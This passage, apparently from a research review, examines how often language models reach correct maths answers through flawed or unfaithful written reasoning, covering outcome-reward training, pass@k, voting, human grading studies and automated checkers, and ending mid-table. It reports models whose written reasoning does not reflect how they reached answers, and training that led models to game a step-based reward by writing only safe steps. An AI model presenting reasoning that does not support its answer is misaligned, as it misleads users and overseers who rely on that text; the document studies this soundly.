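*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion from similar mathematics. The paper proves that if valid chains reach the right answer more often than invalid ones do, then valid chains have a positive advantage on average and invalid chains a negative one. In the egg question, the two valid chains have an average advantage of 1.22, and the eight invalid ones average −0.31 because six of them give wrong answers. Training should therefore make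 valid reasoning more common, even though no one checks the reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the condition can fail if the model has a bias that happens to give right answers. Training would then reinforce the bias.

Their experiments respond to an earlier finding by Yue and colleagues, which *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) summarises. With hundreds of samples per question, models reached higher pass@k before this training than after it. Yue and colleagues concluded that training adds no reasoning that the original model couldn't produce. Wen and colleagues object that pass@k also counts lucky answers. They propose measuring the chance that at least one of K chains has both the right answer and valid reasoning. They call this CoT-Pass@K, and Mang and colleagues call it *verified pass@k*. For the egg question with five chains, pass@k is 92.2% and verified pass@k is 67.2%.

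Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on final answers, sampling up to 1,024 chains per question and using a smaller language model to judge the reasoning. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the original model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K. The 2025 result is more convincing because that contest took place after the original model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the original already found valid solutions within a few attempts. The trained model did no better than the original on Minerva, which contains many physics problems, perhaps because it was trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

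### Testing the two findings against each other

Training on final answers can make valid reasoning more common and still leave flawed reasoning behind a large share of right answers. Suppose training multiplies the probability of every chain that reaches 18 on the egg question by the same factor, until all the model's answers are 18. Valid chains then rise from 20% of the total to 50%, as the theorem predicts, but half of the right answers still come from invalid chains, as at the start. Once every chain in a group reaches the right answer, all the rewards are equal and the advantages are zero, so this question gives no training signal that favors chain 1 over chain 3. Other questions might, since a model that calculates 4 × 6 as 22 will get many of them wrong.

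Measurements during training partly fit this picture. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that the share of its right answers reached through flawed reasoning stayed at about 30% while accuracy rose. Wen and colleagues found that the share of their 32-billion-parameter model's right answers with valid reasoning rose steadily, but on hard questions it rose more slowly than accuracy. After 180 steps the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

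The two studies used different models and different automatic judges, so their results needn't agree. Reasoning could also have improved somewhat even though the share of flawed reasoning stayed at 30%. Ding and colleagues found that flawed reasoning is most common on questions the model rarely gets right. As training progresses, more of the right answers come from such questions, which would raise the overall share of flawed reasoning even if reasoning on each question were getting better.

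The effect of training also depends on the task. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle. They measured how much a model's answer depended on its written reasoning by cutting the chain short at different points. They also tested whether a second model gave the same answer from the reasoning alone as it did when it could see the question. With training, the first measure fell on 19 tasks and the second on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points.

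On a geometry task, the trained model wrote out slopes and equations that led to the answer. On a task about rearranging matrices, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. For tasks that scored low on both measures, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. This suggests that rewarding the final answer improves written reasoning mainly when the model needs the writing to get the answer.

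### Rewarding the working as well

Ding and colleagues tried changing the reward to 1 for a right answer with valid reasoning, 0 for a right answer with flawed reasoning, and −1 for a wrong answer. A small model trained to find errors decides which right answers have flawed reasoning. For the egg pool, chains 1 and 2 now have an advantage of 1.75, chains 3 and 4 have 0.5, and the rest have −0.75. Training still encourages the lucky chains a little. Ding and colleagues chose this deliberately because they had found that fully penalizing those chains from the start slowed early progress. If the pool later has six valid chains, two lucky ones and two wrong ones, the advantage of the lucky chains becomes −0.5, so training starts to discourage them.

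With this reward, accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond was higher than with the ordinary reward at nearly every checkpoint, and fewer right answers came from flawed reasoning. This suggests that training on final answers alone leaves room for reasoning to improve. A different process reward, based on the proportion of steps before the first error, worked badly. The model learned to write only the steps it was very confident of, which produced more unexplained jumps.

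Mang and colleagues replaced the right-or-wrong reward with a mark out of ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a small model learned to apply the schemes by imitating Gemini's marks. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 9,000 problems, once with these marks as the reward and once with the right-or-wrong reward. On AIME 2024, verified pass@1024 was 26.7% with the right-or-wrong reward and 62.6% with the marks, a difference of about 11 of the contest's 30 problems. Ordinary pass@1024 also rose, from about 58% to 84%, so the model trained with marks also reached the right answer on more problems.

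The number of miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer solutions, which give the model more chances to make mistakes. In one solution, the model proved its answer correctly and then made an arithmetic mistake while checking it.

Gemini also judged the results, but a comparison with human labels suggests that it did not favour solutions written to its own marking schemes. It accepted 8 of 152 flawed solutions from the model trained on final answers and 1 of 153 from the model trained on marks. With 1,024 chains per problem, even a small rate of wrong acceptances can let several flawed solutions through, so the 26.7% may be too high.

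The reason the marks worked is less clear. A marking scheme from a much stronger model contains information about how to solve the problem, so Mang and colleagues could not separate the benefit of the format from the benefit of having Gemini as a teacher.

Two smaller experiments also support rewarding the steps. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a reward based 90% on the steps and 10% on the answer gave the highest share of valid chains (60%), though on only 45 questions. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), two solutions on AIME 2025 had faulty steps but the right answer when the reward was one overall mark per solution, and none did when each step got its own mark.

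Mang and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues because the two studies used different baselines. Wen and colleagues compared a model trained on final answers with the original model, while Mang and colleagues compared such a model with one trained on marks for the working. Together, the results suggest that rewarding right answers improves reasoning on some hard problems, and that rewarding the working improves it further.

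### When the error is only in the text

A false positive contains an error in its written reasoning, which may not match what the model computed. The model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates at each token, can carry information that never appears in the text. The "22" in Chain 3 might be a writing slip, with the right answer computed some other way.

Models can recover from errors in their own text. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, changed one number in correct chains and let the models continue. GPT-4 recovered most often when the original number was still visible earlier in the text, and least often when the wrong number appeared twice. All three models they tested recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. Sometimes a model reached the right answer without mentioning the error.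 Its written reasoning then didn't support the answer, but the model may have used the correct figure from the question.

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) copied the activations at one token of a reasoning chain into a run where the same model had to answer directly. Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of GSM8K problems when answering directly and 84.6% with reasoning. For 99.5% of problems, including most of those where the chain had failed, at least one of the copied activations led to the right answer.

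The 99.5% overstates how much the model had worked out because, as with pass@k, one success among many attempts is enough. Mehrafarin and colleagues tried the activations of every token at about half of the model's layers, so a chain of 150 tokens allowed over 2,000 attempts. When they replaced the successful activations with random ones of the same size, 20.7% still produced the right answer. Successes were also much rarer in failed chains than in correct ones.

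On some questions, the model seems to settle on an answer before it has written much. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained a classifier to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from its activations partway through a chain. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the classifier was often correct from the start, long before another model could predict the answer from the text. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, both predictors started near chance and improved together. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) altered the activations to push the model towards a different answer. The answer changed, and the model sometimes invented facts to support the new one.

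Other results suggest that models use the text of the chain to calculate. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) studied short problems made of linked equations. In 40 attempts, replacing the model's internal state just before the chain with the state from another problem never changed the value the chain then wrote. The model restated the equation and calculated from the restated text. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that activations at the first step predict a wrong final answer better than the text does. But copying activations from correct chains into wrong ones reduced accuracy to zero instead of repairing them, so activations that predict an error don't necessarily contain the solution.

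The objection is therefore strongest for questions the model can answer from memory, and weaker for long calculations. It also fits miracle steps well, where the answer plainly didn't come from the written steps. But an answer isn't any better supported because the model recalled or estimated it instead of deriving it in those steps.

The objection makes no difference to people who rely on the text. A student who learns from chain 3, or an engineer who reuses its method, has only the written steps, and those are wrong. Someone who uses only the answer has less reason to care how the model got it, as long as the system will be equally reliable on the next question. Changing the numbers is one way to test this. If the cake takes 3 eggs instead of 2, a model that had really calculated correctly would give the right answer, 17, but the method written in chain 3 still gives 18 because it leaves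 out the cake.

Even without an answer key, a visible error is a reason to doubt the answer. In the egg pool, only two of the eight invalid chains reach the right answer, while both valid ones do. Finding no visible error is weaker evidence, because a model can write a plausible argument for an answer it reached in another way. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore recommend using written reasoning to discount unreliable answers rather than to certify correct ones.

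## How often right answers rest on wrong reasoning, and what selection changes

Two of the four egg chains that end in 18 are invalid. Sampling more chains makes the vote more likely to return 18, but it doesn't improve that proportion. Suppose that on some question each chain has probability v of reaching the right answer by valid reasoning and probability f of being a false positive, so it ends in the right answer with probability v + f. If the right answer wins the vote and the system shows the user one of the winning chains at random, that chain is valid with probability

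v ÷ (v + f)

The number of chains doesn't appear in the formula. Voting uses only final answers, so it can't distinguish a valid chain from a false positive with the same answer.

For the egg question, v and f are both 20%.

| Chains | Vote returns 18 | 18 with a valid chain | 18 with an invalid chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 49% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| 100 | 88% | 44% | 44% |
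| 400 | 99% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

Voting more than doubles both the correct answers with valid reasoning and the correct answers with invalid reasoning here. The gap between overall accuracy and accuracy counting only answers with valid reasoning therefore grows from 20 points to almost 50.

Voting can change the share of a benchmark's right answers that rest on flawed reasoning, because it changes which questions the system gets right. Suppose that on the easy half of a benchmark, 85% of chains reach the right answer by valid reasoning and 5% reach it by flawed reasoning. On the hard half both figures are 20%, but the wrong answers vary so much that the right one is still the most common. A single chain is then right 65% of the time on average, and 19% of its right answers rest on flawed reasoning. A vote over many chains is right on every question, but the chain it displays is flawed 28% of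 the time, because most of the added right answers come from the hard half. Real benchmarks may well behave like this, since Ding, Zhang and colleagues found that flawed reasoning is most common on questions the model rarely gets right. The share can also fall. If a model reaches the right answer to a question only by luck, 2% of the time, and gives a particular wrong answer more often, the vote discards the lucky chains.

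Coverage counts those lucky chains. With v at 0 and f at 2%, the chance that at least one of k chains is right is 1 − 0.98^k, which is 18% for ten chains, 87% for 100 and 99.4% for 256. A benchmark would probably count the question as solved, although the model can't produce a valid solution to it. Where v is above 0, enough sampling closes the gap between pass@k and verified pass@k. With ten chains for the egg question, pass@k is 99.4% and verified pass@k is 89.3%, and with 50 chains both are above 99.9%. A gap that remains at very large k therefore comes from questions where valid chains are extremely rare or absent.

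A selection rule that evaluates the reasoning can change the ratio. If it is w times as likely to pick a given valid chain as a given false positive, the chosen chain in a large pool is valid with probability wv ÷ (wv + f). For the egg question, a w of 3 raises this probability from 50% to 75%. A scorer that rates chain 3 highest could have a w of 1/3, which would lower the probability to 25%.

### Checking selected solutions by hand

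Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check the solutions that selection rules picked from pools of up to 256 chains. (The first author is not the Wang who introduced self-consistency.) They used general-purpose Llama models and Qwen models specialised in mathematics, all from 2024. The problems came from MATH-500, AIME and the olympiad-level set Omni-MATH.

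They tested best-of-N and a weighted vote, using scores from a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Because that model can give negative scores, they rescaled the scores in each pool to run from 0 to 1. For the weighted vote, they checked the highest-scoring chain that gave the winning answer. The score used to choose that chain took its reasoning into account, so w could have been above 1.

Accuracy generally rose with the size of the pool, both on answers alone and after the human check, but a gap between the two remained at every size. Two search methods that build a solution step by step also showed this gap. The results don't test the formula for the plain vote, because the experiments used the weighted vote instead. A large reward model still let flawed solutions through when it had 256 chains to choose from.

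The difference was greatest for pass@N. On AIME, with the largest Qwen model, pass@N was far above best-of-N when only answers counted, but the two were much closer after the human check. A developer who treats the first gap as what a better selection rule could gain would therefore expect too much, because for some of the problems best-of-N missed, no sampled chain reached the right answer by valid reasoning.

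False positives were also more common on harder benchmarks. On AIME, Llama 3.1 70B had a higher false positive rate than a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, mainly because it skipped steps and made more logical errors. One of its solutions lists seven steps for considering cases, deriving a formula, simplifying it and computing a ratio. The model carries out none of them but still gives the correct answer, 245.

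Wang, Yang and colleagues list as a limitation that their study included no models that write long reasoning chains. Mang and colleagues trained a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on final answers, and its verified pass@1024 on AIME 2024 was less than half its ordinary pass@1024. This supports the part of the earlier result about coverage but doesn't address selection.

The best evidence on selection with a reasoning model comes from problems that ask for a proof, which may have no final answer to vote on. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini write eight proofs for each of 60 hard competition problems, and human experts graded them all. A single proof was correct 26% of the time. The proof o4-mini selected was correct 36% of the time when the model marked each proof separately, and 47% of the time when it compared every pair. A knockout tournament,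 which needs only seven comparisons instead of 28, did about 3 percentage points worse than comparing every pair. On a larger set of 134 problems, comparing every pair gained 17 points over a single proof.

So selection can greatly increase the share of valid solutions if the selector reads them. This is a weaker test than one on questions with a final answer, because some of the rejected proofs probably reached false conclusions, and these may be easier to reject than flawed arguments for true ones.

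### What human graders found behind right answers

A few studies have measured v ÷ (v + f) directly by collecting right answers and having experts grade the reasoning behind them. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined solutions by two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems that have a final answer. The models gave the right answer to 117, or 80.1%. Graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning sound in 58 of those, or 49.6%.

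| Source of the problems | Right answers | Sound reasoning among them |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 52 of 59 | 53.8% |
| Online olympiad forum | 52 of 56 | 57.7% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 13 of 31 | 0% |

The zero in the last row comes from only 13 solutions. Even if 20% of such solutions were sound, a sample of 13 would contain no sound ones about once in 18 tries. The paper's introduction gives 57.7% as the share of solutions to the forum problems that are flawed, while its table gives the same figure as the share that are sound. The counts match the table, so the introduction is probably wrong.

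The rate was even lower in *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that drew on 455 problems from the IMO shortlists of 2009 to 2023, the lists of candidates from which a committee picks each year's six problems. Seven evaluators, all former olympiad medallists or people with doctoral training, graded solutions from five reasoning models. On problems with a final answer, the models were right between 30.8% and 63.2% of the time. For three of the models, none of the right answers came with a fully correct solution. For the other two, the shares were 12.5% and 14.3%.

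Those two percentages match one in eight and two in 14, so they may be based on very few solutions. The paper also reports that DeepSeek's model solved 3.8% of the problems overall, but no whole number of problems out of 455 gives that figure. The evaluators probably graded each model on only part of the set.

One of their examples shows why olympiad problems are so prone to this. The problem asks for all functions f that satisfy f(x² − y²) = x·f(x) − y·f(y). The model tries f(x) = kx, finds that it works, and stops. The answer is right, but nearly all the difficulty lies in proving that there are no other solutions. A contestant who wrote only this would get few marks, but it would get full credit if only the final answer were checked. On such problems, checking the final answer mostly tests whether the model can guess a pattern.

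Right answers rest on wrong reasoning much more often when the problems come from contests that ask only for an answer. Dekoninck and colleagues collected right answers to 112 such problems from 2025, including that year's AIME, and had former olympiad contestants grade the solutions. Three models had similar accuracy on answers but differed greatly when a valid solution was also required. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy. OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30% and fell to 59.5%, so roughly a third of its right answers lacked a valid argument.

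When two graders judged the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each was wrong about 5% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one grader missed an error, so the true rates of flawed reasoning may be slightly higher than the reported ones. Such a small undercount would hardly matter for o3, but it would matter for a model whose measured rate is only 8%.

Problem difficulty explains part of the spread between studies. Guo and colleagues used the same two models and the same grading rules throughout, but their rates ranged from 0% to 57.7% depending on the source of the problems. Models also improved quickly. In the spring of 2025, none of the models that Mahdavi and colleagues tested proved more than 4% of the shortlist problems, while o4-mini proved almost 20% of those in the Open Proof Corpus.

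### How the definition of a flaw moves the rate

Part of the spread also comes from how graders treat omitted steps, so the same solution could pass in one study and fail in another. Guo and colleagues count any logical gap as a flaw. Mahdavi and colleagues call a solution only partially correct if it omits a crucial step. Dekoninck and colleagues told their graders in advance which omissions to accept and how many small mistakes to forgive, to avoid overly strict marking.

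*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) contains two sets of instructions for an automatic grader that differ in this way. The standard instructions are to check whether the solution is logically sound and has the right answer. The strict instructions are to pretend not to know much mathematics, and they include the line "Do not fill in gaps yourself."

In one solution that Wang, Yang and colleagues count as a false positive, the model has to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for all x from 0 to 1. The model assumes that the expression equals 1, −1 and 1 at the start, middle and end of the interval. It solves for a, b and c, gets 17, and checks that this polynomial meets the condition. Everything it writes about that polynomial is true, and this shows that 17 is possible. But it doesn't show that no other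 polynomial gives a larger value, although it claims to have confirmed this. A strict grader would fail the solution, while a lenient one might see it as a standard method with the justification left out.

Counting only false statements would be too lenient, however. The Llama solution that listed seven steps and carried out none contains hardly any false statements, yet it gives no reason to believe the answer.

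Harmless errors raise a similar difficulty. In another example from Wang, Yang and colleagues, a model has to find the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It calculates the sum as 3.318 instead of 3.847, but still gives the correct answer, 3. They list this as a calculation error, although they also let their checkers ignore minor errors that don't affect the answer. Yeadon and colleagues would count it among the slips that don't change the conclusion.

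Gaps in rigour made up 73 of the 131 errors that Mang and colleagues listed. If they accounted for the same share of the 59 flawed solutions that Guo and colleagues found, a more lenient grader who passed those solutions would lower the share of right answers with flawed reasoning from 50% to about 22%. This estimate is rough, and the true split could be quite different because the two studies used different problems and models. But a change of this size would be larger than most of the differences between models that such studies report.

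A partial-credit scale doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to choose a pass mark. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts graded university-level proofs from 0 to 1, and a proof passed if it scored at least 0.9. Many proofs scored about 0.75, meaning the structure was sound but the argument had a few subtle, fatal gaps. Lowering the pass mark to 0.75 would count all of these as successes. The stricter mark seems right here, because a fatal gap is more than a matter of presentation.

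Even experts who use the same form disagree far more about a solution's logic than about its answer. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), which uses research-level problems, two graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether a solution reached the correct result, but only 66.7% of the time on whether it contained incorrect logic. If every disagreement is a mistake by one of the two, as Dekoninck and colleagues assumed, each grader is wrong about logic roughly 21% of the time. Some of these disagreements surely reflect different standards rather than mistakes. In other cases, the second grader didn't know that a theorem the model had cited existed.

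A rate of flawed reasoning is hard to interpret without knowing the grading rules and the instructions the model received. A model asked only for a number doesn't need to justify every step, so it seems unfair to grade its notes as a proof. Automatic graders also make mistakes. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested frontier models on judging solutions with valid answers but trivial flaws in the reasoning, and some scored as low as 52%.

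### Comparisons on models from 2026

Newer models do much better on proofs, but they still score well below what they score on answers. Schmitt and colleagues keep adding problems and models to their benchmark, which by 2026 had 77 problems from research mathematicians. The mathematician who wrote each problem grades the proofs, and many problems also have follow-up questions that a program can mark. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced a complete solution to 49% of the problems and scored 75% on the final answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced complete solutions to 46% of the problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 to 32%.

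The 49% covers all 77 problems and the 75% covers only the 45 that have both kinds of marking, so we can't conclude from them that a third of GPT-5.4's right answers rest on bad reasoning. The follow-up questions can also be easier than the main one. One problem asks for a formula that counts certain graphs for every value of a number g, and the follow-ups ask for the count at g = 3, 8 and 10,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the first few counts correctly, then claimed without any basis that the formula had to be quadratic. It deserved the credit it got for g = 3 because it had calculated that case properly. Grok 4 received two marks out of three for a brief sketch whose formula still contained a sum, so its solution was incomplete but not necessarily wrong.

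The correlation between answer scores and proof marks was 0.51, so answer scores are a rough guide to how well a model can prove things.

Schmitt and colleagues found that a typical flawed solution contains a single false claim or simplifying assumption, which the model presents confidently, often as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes take the same shortcut independently. In a vote across models, the shared mistake would then count as confirmation, much as it does in a vote across chains.

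Checking proofs by computer settles most arguments about omitted steps. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write proofs in a very small formal language and checked every step mechanically. Their checker tolerates minor deviations in notation and reports the first real error.

| Model | Answers on MATH-500 | Valid proofs on a basic logic task |
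|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

Three models scored within four points of one another on answers, but their proof scores differed by as much as 59 points. The two tests use different problems, so the table doesn't give the rate of false positives on MATH-500. The unfamiliar notation could also explain part of the difference. But Gemini's result shows that the gap between answers and reasoning can close, at least on basic tasks.

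Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write an invalid step that they reject when given it in isolation. This is encouraging for selection because it suggests that a model can sometimes detect flaws in its own chains.

### Voting and faithfulness

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) examines whether voting changes how faithful the reasoning is. It tests four models on 100 GSM8K problems, with pools of 1, 5 and 20 chains. Faithfulness is scored from 0 to 1.

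| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 chains | Faithfulness with 1, 5 and 20 chains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 |

Mehta concludes that the effect of voting depends on the model and suggests that Claude "overthinks" and talks itself out of correct first impressions, but the numbers don't support this.

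The faithfulness test compares each chain's answer with the one the model gives without reasoning. A chain scores 1 if the two differ, on the assumption that the reasoning changed the answer, and 0 if they match. Suppose the model answers 18 when asked the egg question directly. Chains 1 to 4 then score 0 and the six chains with wrong answers score 1, so the pool's faithfulness of 0.6 comes entirely from mistakes. Chains 1 and 3 get the same score because they end in the same answer, so the test can't separate valid reasoning from a false positive. It also tends to rate a model as more faithful the more errors it makes on questions it could have answered directly. A matching answer doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect, because a model can do an easy sum with or without writing out the steps.

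The comparison between pool sizes has a more basic problem. Mehta scores every chain in the pool, not just the winners, and takes the average. The direct answer comes from a run at temperature 0, so it should be nearly the same each time. Each chain has the same chance of differing from it whether the pool holds 5 chains or 20, so the average should stay the same apart from random variation. A rise from 0.27 to 0.89, followed by a fall to 0.66, can't be an effect of voting.

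A software fault is a more likely explanation. The direct answer had a limit of 50 tokens, and a blank, cut-off or misread reply would differ from the chain's answer and so count as faithful.

The accuracy figures also suggest an error. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% with one chain on grade-school problems, while Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, scored 93% on the same benchmark in the logs that Bay and Yearick analysed. The prompt asked for a final numeric answer but didn't specify a format. The extractor looked first for a boxed number, then for the phrase "the answer is", then for a number after an equals sign at the end of a line, and only then for the last number in the text. If chain 1 wrote "4 × 6 = 24" on one line and "That leaves 18 eggs" on the next, this extractor would return 24. The limit of 1,024 tokens per chain may also have cut off some longer responses.

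One of the paper's own examples also suggests this. A babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, so the right answer is $10, but the five extracted answers were 10, 12, 12, 12 and 10. Mehta attributes the wrong answers to rounding, but rounding doesn't turn 10 into 12. The question gives 12 as the hourly rate, so a faulty extractor could easily have picked it up.

Other figures are inconsistent too. An accuracy of 74.3% is impossible on 100 problems, and the paper's breakdown by difficulty implies 74%. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's 0.27 is 0.23 to 0.31, less than half as wide as it should be for 100 yes-or-no results. For the other three models, faithfulness moved by about 0.1 at most, up for one and down for two, roughly as expected if voting had no effect on the average.

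### Other subjects and other languages

Mathematics is unusual because most questions have many possible answers, so guesses are seldom right. If a model reasons validly 60% of the time and otherwise guesses, then on a four-option test it guesses the right answer another 10% of the time, and 14% of all its right answers are false positives. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a fracture, it guesses the right answer another 20% of the time, and a quarter of its right answers are false positives. Voting makes the right answer nearly certain to win in both cases, but it does not change these shares of false positives.

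Measured rates are lower for factual questions in English. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) gave six open models multiple-choice questions on history, politics and global facts in six languages. They translated each response into English if necessary, removed the final answer, and had a language model work out which option the remaining reasoning supported. They counted a response as inconsistent if that option differed from the original answer.

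In the egg pool, this test would catch chain 4, where the working gives 16 but the final answer is 18. It would miss chain 3, where the working leads to 18. It would also miss a chain that reaches the right option from false facts, so it finds only some false positives.

Between 0.9% and 3.1% of the English responses were inconsistent, depending on the model, compared with 8.5% to 13.3% of the Korean ones. These figures include wrong answers, where inconsistency is much more common. Ovalle and colleagues also give the rates for wrong answers alone, and from the two sets one can work out the rate for right answers. Qwen3-32B, for example, answered 78.4% of the Korean questions correctly. Its reasoning was inconsistent in 9.81% of all its Korean responses and in 18.8% of the wrong ones, so the rate for right answers is

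(9.81 − 0.216 × 18.8) ÷ 0.784 = 7.3%

Across the six models, the same calculation puts the share of right answers that the reasoning doesn't support at 0.6% to 2.0% in English and 6.3% to 8.9% in Korean. Accuracy changed much less, falling from 87–89% in English to 77–82% in Korean. A developer who compared only the answers would see a modest loss in Korean but miss that the share of unsupported right answers rose at least threefold.

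In one Korean response, the model had to say what fraction of the world's population lived in poorer countries in 1997. It reasoned that the fraction must be large, suggested "40% or 55%", and said it needed more data. Reasoning like this doesn't support any single option, so any answer that follows is a guess.

Some of the difference between the languages may come from the method. A Spanish speaker found translation errors in 2 of 30 responses, but Ovalle and colleagues don't report a similar check for Korean, where errors may be more common. The automatic grader also agreed with human annotators on which option the reasoning supported in only 15 of 24 cases. This low agreement makes the exact rates uncertain, though the sample is small. The ranking of the languages is more trustworthy, since Korean had the highest rate for all six models. Qwen3-32B had a lower rate with its thinking mode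 on in five of the six languages, and in Ukrainian the two modes were almost equal.

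## Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Most of the rates in the previous section come from people reading solutions, which is slow. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) needed over 500 hours of human work to label 200 solutions step by step for *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark of recent olympiad problems. That is about two and a half hours per solution. At that rate, grading ten chains on each of 1,000 questions would take one expert more than twelve years of full-time work. Some checks take less human work, but they miss different things.

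| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert graders | most errors, including false assumptions | some subtle errors; experts disagree about gaps | hours per solution on hard problems |
| Marking scheme for each problem | missing key steps | errors the scheme doesn't foresee | one scheme per problem |
| LLM judge | many false statements | gaps behind a right answer | one or more model calls per chain |
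| Process reward model | errors visible within a step | steps that look fine alone but don't follow | one quick pass per chain |
| Comparison across chains | claims on which chains conflict | errors that most chains share | several chains per question |
| Altered question | answers that come from memory or luck | which step is wrong | new questions with new answers |
| Machine-checked proof | every invalid step | a formal statement that doesn't match the question | translation into a formal language |

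### Marking schemes, step scores and comparisons

A marking scheme for the egg question might give one point for finding 24 eggs, one for subtracting both the 2 and the 4, and one for the answer 18. Chains 1 and 2 would get three points, chain 4 would get two and chain 3 would get one, so the scheme exposes both false positives. But a marking scheme can be unfair to an unusual method. In the cycling problem that Wang and colleagues used, a point for writing "60 − 20 − 15" would penalise a solver who first works out that the second stop was at mile 45.

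Graders can also apply the same scheme differently. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Still, they agreed with each other better than any language model tested agreed with the expert grades.

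A process reward model takes little enough compute to run on every chain in a pool. *Beyond Correctness* used one to filter training data. In about 2,000 samples from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Anthropic's Claude judged the reasoning flawed in 26% of the right answers. Discarding the half of the right answers with the lowest step scores removed 66% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed 50%, though, and the filter must also have removed about 44% of the valid ones. The flawed share of the remaining right answers fell from 26% to 18%. The filter is useful for training data, where losing valid solutions does little harm, but it is much too inaccurate to decide whether a particular chain is valid.

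Other methods compare the chains with one another. Xu, Diao and colleagues, in *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, sample five chains and use a small model to estimate whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. For each pair of chains, they score each sentence in one chain by the best support it gets from the other chain, and keep the lowest score. They average these lowest scores over all pairs and combine the result with the agreement among the answers.

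In one example, four chains called an actor American and one correctly said Canadian. The majority made the wrong answer seem reliable, but the chains contradicted one another about the actor, and the combined score flagged the answer as doubtful. Across 45 combinations of dataset and model, all with older models, the method beat simple vote-counting by 5.1 points on F1, a measure that balances how many wrong answers a method catches against how many of the answers it flags are actually wrong.

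Xu and colleagues were looking for wrong answers rather than bad reasoning behind right ones, but their comparison would still show that chain 3 has 22 where chains 1 and 2 have 24. It would do less well with chains 5, 6 and 7, which agree with one another because they all leave out the cake. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, go further. They sample five chains and write a new one from the steps that several of them share. This should remove mistakes that appear in only one chain, but it keeps any mistake that most of the chains make, and it may drop a correct step that appears in only one.

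Altering the question tests the method behind an answer. If an evaluator deletes the number of eggs in the omelette, the egg question has no answer, and a model that still gives 18 is probably remembering the original. Changing the cake's 2 eggs to 3 would likewise expose the method in chain 3. The model writes a new chain for each version, so the test shows how it tends to solve such questions but doesn't show whether a chain a user has already received is valid.

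### Right answers with deliberately broken reasoning

A language model is the most flexible of the checkers that are easy to run, since it can read almost any argument and explain its verdict. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues tested whether models detect bad reasoning when the answer is right. They took problems with correct solutions from the benchmarks GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench and broke the reasoning while keeping the answer, which produced 1,001 flawed solutions of four kinds. The last column shows what each kind would look like for the egg question.

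| Flaw | What the researchers did | Egg version |
|---|---|---|
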